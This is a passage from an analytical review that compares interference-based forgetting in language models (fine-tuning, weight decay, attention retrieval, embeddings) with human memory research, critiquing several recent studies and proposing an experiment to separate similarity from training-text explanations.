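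They explain this with a linear associative memory. One training step on a new fact with answer $a$ changes the score of any answer $y$ to an old question by approximately

$$\eta\;\big(u_y \cdot (u_a - \bar u)\big)\;\big(k_{\text{new}} \cdot k_{\text{old}}\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $u_y$ and $u_a$ are the vectors for the two answers, and $\bar u$ is the average answer vector, weighted by the model's current predictions. The last factor is the same key overlap as in the error term. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece, while learning the same about "Loc_fcfb46ee" has much less effect. However, the experiment tested subjects with similar names and did not test whether a new fact about Milan would harm an old one.

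A fact that a model no longer recalls may still be in its weights. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on twenty invented facts, one after another. When the training for each fact repeated a single statement, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts after training on all twenty. With 24 varied examples per fact, it correctly answered 46%. Retention of a fact depended much more on how the later facts were trained than on how that fact was trained.

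O'Neill and colleagues then looked at facts that were taught through repeated statements and on which the model failed every question. Training on such a fact had raised the log-probability of a sentence stating it, and a median of 69% of that rise remained at the end. Of the wrong answers, 68.8% contained material from a later fact, as retroactive interference would predict. But a sentence can remain likely even if the model can't use it to answer questions. Repeated statements also changed the weights more than varied examples did, which may partly explain the greater forgetting.

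Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, provide stronger evidence that facts can survive a collapse in recall. They trained OLMo 2 1B on facts about invented people, whose employers, cities and other details were chosen at random. The model's recall of facts it already knew collapsed, recovered as the same training continued, then slowly declined. The new training data never included the old facts, so the recovery must have come from information still in the weights.

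In this account, the keys of all facts share a component, so training on the new facts moves the model's vectors for all the old ones in the same direction, towards the new answers. This shift hides the old answers but mostly preserves the differences between them. Networks also rescale their vectors to a fixed size, so a large shift shrinks the part specific to each fact. This shrinking eventually interferes with the new facts too, and training reverses the shift. Changes specific to individual facts continue to build up and cause the slow decline.

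Palit and colleagues tested this by removing the largest direction of change from each weight matrix. This largely eliminated the collapse, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. When they trained the model on real products and their manufacturers instead, the old facts never recovered during training, but the same removal restored most of them. Much of the early loss is therefore a failure to retrieve facts the model still has, as it is for facts in a prompt, but some of the damage lasts.

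### Weight decay

Weights don't change between training steps, so a stored model can't forget anything however long it goes unused. The closest equivalent to decay is *weight decay*, a routine part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If the learning rate at step $i$ is $\gamma_i$ and the weight decay setting is $\lambda$, the fraction of a change made at step $t_1$ that directly remains at step $t_2$ is

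$$w = \prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2} (1 - \gamma_i \lambda)$$

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, half would remain after about 23,000 steps.

Weight decay alone reduces all the scores in a linear associative memory by the same proportion, so the highest-scoring answer stays the same. But it weakens old facts relative to newer ones. Suppose a memory holds only "Paul has a guitar", weight decay halves it, and training then adds "Paul lives in Dublin" at full strength. With the same keys as before, a query about what Paul has now gives the guitar a score of 0.5 and Dublin 0.64. Without the decay, the guitar would have scored higher, so the error requires both decay and interference.

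Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, measured how much a model forgets as training continues. They mixed benchmark questions into part of the training text of a model with 124 million parameters, repeating some of them 144 times, then continued training on new text. At first the model did much better on these questions than on ones it had not seen. After about 12.5 billion more tokens, this advantage had disappeared.

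The further training was repeated with different settings to see how much of this forgetting came from weight decay. The model forgot faster with stronger weight decay, so shrinking the weights does contribute. But forgetting was always faster than the formula for $w$ predicts, and it was only somewhat slower with no weight decay. Much of the forgetting must therefore come from the changes that training makes to fit later text. Forgetting also levelled off before it was complete when the later training kept repeating the same 100 million tokens. Weight decay shrinks the weights whether or not the text is new, so it doesn't explain why repetition made a difference.

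*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) also links stronger weight decay to weaker retention, because models trained with stronger decay had a smaller gap between their performance on training text and on unseen text. That comparison does not show whether retention weakened because weight decay shrank the weights or because later training overwrote them.

Bordt and colleagues only partly separate interference from decay. They tested exact benchmark questions rather than facts in new wording, and they did not vary how closely the later text resembled the questions. Kaplan and colleagues varied similarity and found that it made a large difference. They also tried several strengths of weight decay during fine-tuning, and the amount of forgetting stayed about the same as with the standard setting.

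## How closely the resemblance to human memory holds

People and language models both recall a fact less well when similar facts compete with it. Similar results can have different causes, so a comparison also has to consider how each system stores and finds a memory. In *Key-value memory in the brain*, Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025) propose that the brain, like a transformer, uses one representation (the key) to find a memory and another (the value) to hold its content. In their account, the hippocampus stores the keys and the neocortex stores the values.

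### Keys and values in the brain

The index of a book separates the two in this way. Index entries have to be easy to tell apart, while the pages they point to have to be accurate and complete. Gershman and colleagues describe many models of memory with one formula:

$$\hat v = \sum_n \alpha_n v_n, \qquad \alpha = \sigma(S(K, q))$$

Here $S$ measures how similar the query $q$ is to each stored key in $K$, and $\sigma$ can exaggerate the differences between these similarities. If $\sigma$ leaves them unchanged, the formula describes a linear associative memory. If $\sigma$ is softmax, it describes attention. A system that returned only the best match would avoid mixing memories, but a little noise could make it return the wrong memory.

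Some of the evidence for separate keys comes from rats that learned to expect a shock in one place. A day later they froze in that place but not in a second one, and a week later they froze in both. Briefly returning them to the first place restored the distinction, but not in rats with a damaged hippocampus. Gershman and colleagues take this to mean that the hippocampus uses a specific cue to find a specific memory. People, too, can often tell they know an answer before they can produce it, as if they had matched a key without yet retrieving its value.

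Gershman and colleagues also argue that retrieval failures, usually caused by interference, limit memory more than storage does. In a 1970 experiment by Richard Shiffrin, people studied a series of lists and then recalled the list before the latest one. How well they recalled it depended on its length and not on the length of the latest list. If new items had pushed old ones out of storage, a longer latest list should have impaired recall more. In a later experiment, people learned where words belonged. After longer delays, they more often failed to recall a location at all, but the locations they did recall were as precise as after shorter delays.

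These results count against displacement and gradual blurring, but they don't show that memories are permanent. A memory must have survived if a better cue brings it back. If none of the cues tried so far work, the memory may be gone or may only need a different cue. The experiment on locations also doesn't identify interference as the cause, because a process that made whole memories inaccessible over time would produce the same pattern.

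Gershman and colleagues call their links between the brain and key-value systems speculative, and say it is still an open question how neurons would implement such a memory. The brain's keys may also be more flexible than a transformer's. When two routes overlapped, the hippocampal activity each route produced for the shared part became less similar as learning continued, which would help keep the routes apart. The keys in a transformer's cache never change, so a model can learn to separate similar facts only through training. The theory predicts that the separation in the brain is reversible, but nobody has tested this.

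A simulation by Gershman and colleagues shows how a lost skill might survive in a network's weights. A small network learned to tell the handwritten digits 0 and 1 apart with about 99% accuracy, then learned to tell T-shirts from trousers. Its accuracy on the digits fell to about 9%. Each training step adds a small change to a weight matrix, so the final matrix is

$$W = W_0 + \sum_{\text{digits}} x_n^\top e_n + \sum_{\text{clothes}} x_n^\top e_n$$

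where $x_n$ is the layer's input at step $n$ and $e_n$ is the scaled error signal. Multiplying the digits sum by a large enough number restored the network's ability to recognise digits without further training. But the network stores only the total. The experimenters needed a separate record of the training steps to know which part to strengthen, so this is weaker evidence for a surviving memory than a cue that brings one back.

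### Competition among sentence embeddings

Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, asked whether retrieval by similarity is enough to produce a human forgetting curve. They used sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a model computes for whole sentences, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. They stored 1,000 facts with ages of up to 30 simulated days and scored each stored vector $m$ against a question $q$:

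$$\text{score} = \cos(q, m) \times (1 + \beta t)^{-0.5}$$

The cosine measures similarity, $t$ is the fact's age, and $\beta$ sets the speed of decay. The system recalled a fact if the right vector had the highest score.

In people, recall declines over time roughly as a power law, $t^{-b}$, with an exponent $b$ of about 0.5. Barman and colleagues report an exponent of 0.46 with 10,000 distracting sentences, so recall falls by 27% each time a fact's age doubles. With the same decay function and no competitors, they report an exponent of about 0.009, or a loss of 0.6% per doubling. They conclude that competition, not time, produces the forgetting.

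The forgetting curve still depends on the decay function as well as on competitors. Barman and colleagues wrote decay into the scoring rule and took its form from research on human forgetting. Decay can do little on its own because they define recall by rank, and a memory with no competitors ranks first however low its score. Competitors alone should not produce the curve either, because without any effect of age they would harm old and new facts equally.

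The close match with people also depends on tuning. Barman and colleagues tried 24 combinations of noise and decay speed. They acknowledge that the exponent of 0.46 comes from a tuned range. Five runs with different random seeds gave exponents between 0.342 and 0.823.

The two exponents may not even come from the same set-up. The figure of 0.009 matches a separate experiment with 200 target sentences from Wikipedia, in which 10,000 competitors from the same articles raised the exponent only to 0.105. That experiment used two embedding models, BGE-large and MiniLM, and also made the stored vectors noisier with age:

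| Model and vector size | Competitors | Exponent | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large, reduced to 64 | None | 0.009 | 99.0% |
| BGE-large, reduced to 64 | 10,000 from other articles | 0.078 | 91.7% |
| BGE-large, reduced to 64 | 10,000 from the same articles | 0.105 | 87.8% |
| BGE-large, reduced to 64 | 40,000 from the same articles | 0.161 | 81.4% |
| BGE-large, full size (1,024) | 40,000 from the same articles | 0.002 | 99.8% |
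| MiniLM, full size (384) | None | 0.678 | 26.8% |

The first four rows support interference, since forgetting increased with the number of competitors and was somewhat greater when they were similar to the targets. The last row is harder to explain, because MiniLM forgot most of the sentences even without added competitors. Barman and colleagues report that nearly all the variation in MiniLM's vectors lies in about 16 dimensions, which leaves little room to keep sentences apart. But they report the same for BGE-large, which forgot almost nothing at full size, so some other difference between the models must matter.

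The forgetting experiments also ranked whole sentences by a single score rather than testing a language model's recall. A transformer combines many attention heads over many layers and then has to produce an answer. All five authors list the company Sentra as an affiliation and declare financial interests in Dynamis Labs, Inc. The results are reasonable evidence that retrieval by similarity can produce interference, but the agreement with the human exponent adds little to that evidence.

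### Attention and reading times

Studies of reading compare attention with people's behaviour more directly. Readers have to connect a verb to its subject, which may be many words back. People read "was complaining" more slowly after "the resident who said that the warehouse was dangerous" than after "the resident who was living near the dangerous warehouse". In the slower version, "the warehouse" is also the subject of a verb, so it competes with "the resident".

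Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2025), in *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval*, estimated this competition from how widely a model spreads its attention. If a word has $n$ earlier tokens and $a_j$ is the share of attention on token $j$, the measure for one head is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log_2 n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j \log_2 a_j$$

It is 0 when all the attention goes to one token and 1 when every token gets the same amount. An equal split between two of eight earlier tokens gives 1/3.

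They used this measure to predict how long 180 people took to read each word of ten English stories, after accounting for influences such as word length, frequency and predictability. When the measure came from an ordinary transformer, people took 1.77 milliseconds longer per word for each standard deviation increase, against an average of 335 milliseconds. When it came from a Transformer Grammar, a model that can attend to a whole phrase as one item, they took 2.91 milliseconds longer.

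If words with more spread-out attention are also further from the words they depend on, the attention measure could reflect decay. Yoshida and colleagues therefore added a distance measure, which counts the content words between a word and the phrases it combines with. The attention measure still predicted an increase of 2.93 milliseconds, and distance predicted 0.32. Each measure improved the predictions when added to the other, so they capture different things.

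Yoshida and colleagues made this comparison only with the Transformer Grammar, so their result does not show the same separation in an ordinary transformer. The smaller effect of distance could mean that decay matters less in reading, or that counting content words measures decay poorly. Attention can also spread for reasons other than confusion, for example because several earlier words are useful.

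Clark, Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times*, tested whether adding decay makes a transformer more like a human reader. They gave a two-layer model ALiBi, the penalty for distance that Press and colleagues designed. People usually take longer over words that are harder to predict, so Clark and colleagues used the model's word probabilities to predict reading times in six collections of English texts. Their score measures how much these probabilities improved the predictions:

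| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| No distance penalty | 2,149 |
| Penalty added after training | 2,088 |
| Penalty present during training, same slope in every head | 2,288 at best |
| Penalty present during training, different slopes | 2,553 |

The penalty helped only when the model was trained with it, and a mixture of slow and fast decay worked best. Heads with fast decay attended more to the subjects and objects of verbs, which are usually close by. In the second layer, a head with slower decay gave the highest average attention to the more distant words that pronouns refer to.

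These results suggest that standard transformers lack a kind of decay that affects human reading, but the improvement could have other causes. The model with mixed slopes was also better at predicting the next word, and better prediction generally went with a closer fit to reading times. The models trained with the penalty also used it in place of rotary encoding. More than 60% of the gain came from one collection, in which 14 people read an Agatha Christie novel. Reading times also mostly reflect connections within a few sentences, so they are weak evidence about recall of a fact from thousands of words earlier.

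### Keeping track of the latest value

Wang and Sun describe a larger difference between people and models. They write that as old values accumulate, people's recall of the latest value levels off, while recall in the models they tested kept getting worse. For the human result, they cite *Updating of working memory* (2009). In that study, Oberauer and Vockenberg asked people to remember several letters or patterns at different positions on a screen and replaced these items up to 20 times per trial.

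Vockenberg's 2006 dissertation, *Updating of Representations in Working Memory*, appears to describe the same experiments and reports the accuracies. People tracking two letters reported both correctly in about 90% of trials in one experiment and 97% in another. With five letters, they reported all five correctly in 72% of trials. These averages combine trials with 1 to 20 updates, so they show that people cope well with a moderate number of old values but do not show where, or whether, recall levels off.

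The models' test was much harder than the one people took, with up to 400 values in each of 46 categories. In the letter experiments, people set their own pace, and the letters came from a set of only five or nine. Nobody knows how people would do on the models' version. Human recall can also keep falling over longer timescales, as in Underwood's comparison of people who had learned up to twenty earlier lists. Some newer models can handle many old values when they track one variable, as GPT-5 did with 256.

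The mechanisms still differ. A person who knows that only the latest letter matters can try to discard the old one when a replacement appears, but a transformer keeps every old value unchanged in its cache and has to find the latest one when asked. Wang and Sun also cite evidence that people remember better when told to discard old information, while a similar instruction barely helped the models.

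However, people do not discard old values completely. Vockenberg found that in some conditions people took longer to update a position when the new letter had recently been at the other position than when it had recently been at the same one. They must have kept some memory of where the letter had been, although this effect had mostly disappeared after four updates. Szmalec, Verbruggen and colleagues (2011) found in *Control of interference during working memory updating* that constant updating makes people more vulnerable to proactive interference in the N-back task. Updating prevents people from linking items firmly to their contexts, so a familiar item can seem correct even though it appeared at the wrong time. The models in Gong's N-back test made a similar mistake when they accepted lures.

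### Which direction does more harm

In all 39 models that Chattaraj and Raj compared, earlier material interfered more with recall than later material did. People usually show the reverse when they learn pairs of items and are tested immediately. But their results depend on the procedure, and proactive interference (from earlier material) can be stronger when they practice the earlier material more or the category changes.

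The models' test had up to 299 values before the latest one, while a typical human experiment uses one earlier list and one later list. The difference in direction may therefore come partly from the procedure. The number of values alone can't explain it, though, because the first value also had 299 competitors. A fairer comparison would give people and models the same stream of updates. Claude Opus 4.5 was almost equally good at both kinds of recall, so the imbalance is probably not inevitable in transformers.

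Chattaraj and Raj explain the imbalance with a distinction from human memory research. They think recall of the first value depends on consolidation, the process that stabilizes a new memory, while recall of the latest value depends on choosing between competing memories. As evidence, they report that models' scores on the two kinds of recall were only weakly correlated (0.21). With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.11 to 0.49, and they acknowledge that a single mechanism could still explain both.

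Consolidation also has no obvious counterpart in a prompt. Later learning may disrupt a human memory that has not yet stabilised, but a transformer's cache entry for the first value stays the same whatever text follows.

### Similar retrieval or human text

People and language models may show interference because both retrieve by similarity. Alternatively, models may learn human patterns of remembering from the text people write, as Janik suggested for most of GPT-J's human-like behaviour.

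Barman and colleagues' results on false memories fit both explanations. People who study a list such as "bed, rest, awake, tired, dream" often wrongly remember seeing "sleep", which was not on the list. The researchers counted a word as remembered if its embedding was similar enough to those of the studied words. At a threshold that rejected all unrelated words, this rule wrongly accepted 58% of the missing related words, compared with about 55% for people. The closeness of this match depends on the threshold. Raising it from 0.82 to 0.84 would have rejected the missing word in all four lists for which they give separate figures. But the missing words were consistently closer to the lists than unrelated words were. Retrieval by similarity causes this confusion, and "bed" and "sleep" are similar because of how people use them in writing.

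The case for similarity is stronger for interference between facts. The word-matching retriever in *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* did much worse with conflicting notes than with unrelated ones, although word matching involves no learned habits of human memory. It is also unclear why human text would teach a model to forget what Paul owns. Training rewards correct predictions, so remembering the guitar should help whenever it comes up again. Human text could still contribute to interference if it seldom requires readers to keep many facts about one person apart, because a model would then get little practice at doing so.

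However, similarity does not determine how much interference occurs, since the two-layer transformers that Gong trained on the N-back task learned to avoid most of it. The text explanation also seems more plausible for the effects of position, because writers may return to recent subjects more often than to distant ones.

Chattaraj and Raj suggest disabling attention heads and comparing a model at different stages of training to find out whether the imbalance between first and latest values comes from the architecture or from learning. Comparing stages would show when the imbalance appears, but an imbalance that grew during training could still have either cause, because the model learns its queries and keys then.

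A more decisive experiment would change the text and the retrieval method separately. One transformer would learn from ordinary human text and another from artificial text about invented people, in which questions are equally likely to concern recent and distant facts. A third model would learn from human text but look up facts by an exact match of subject and relation. The experimenter would then add compatible facts about Paul and, for comparison, the same number of facts about other people. The two explanations predict different results:

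| Model | If similarity causes the interference | If human text causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attention, human text | Facts about Paul do more harm | Facts about Paul do more harm |
| Standard attention, artificial text | Facts about Paul do more harm | Little difference |
| Exact lookup, human text | Little difference | Facts about Paul do more harm |

Both causes could contribute, in which case the size of the difference in each model would matter more than whether it appears. The artificial text would also have to vary how many facts it gives about each person, because a model trained on only one fact per person might fail from lack of practice with several. And all three models would need to recall a single fact about Paul equally well before the experimenter added any others.
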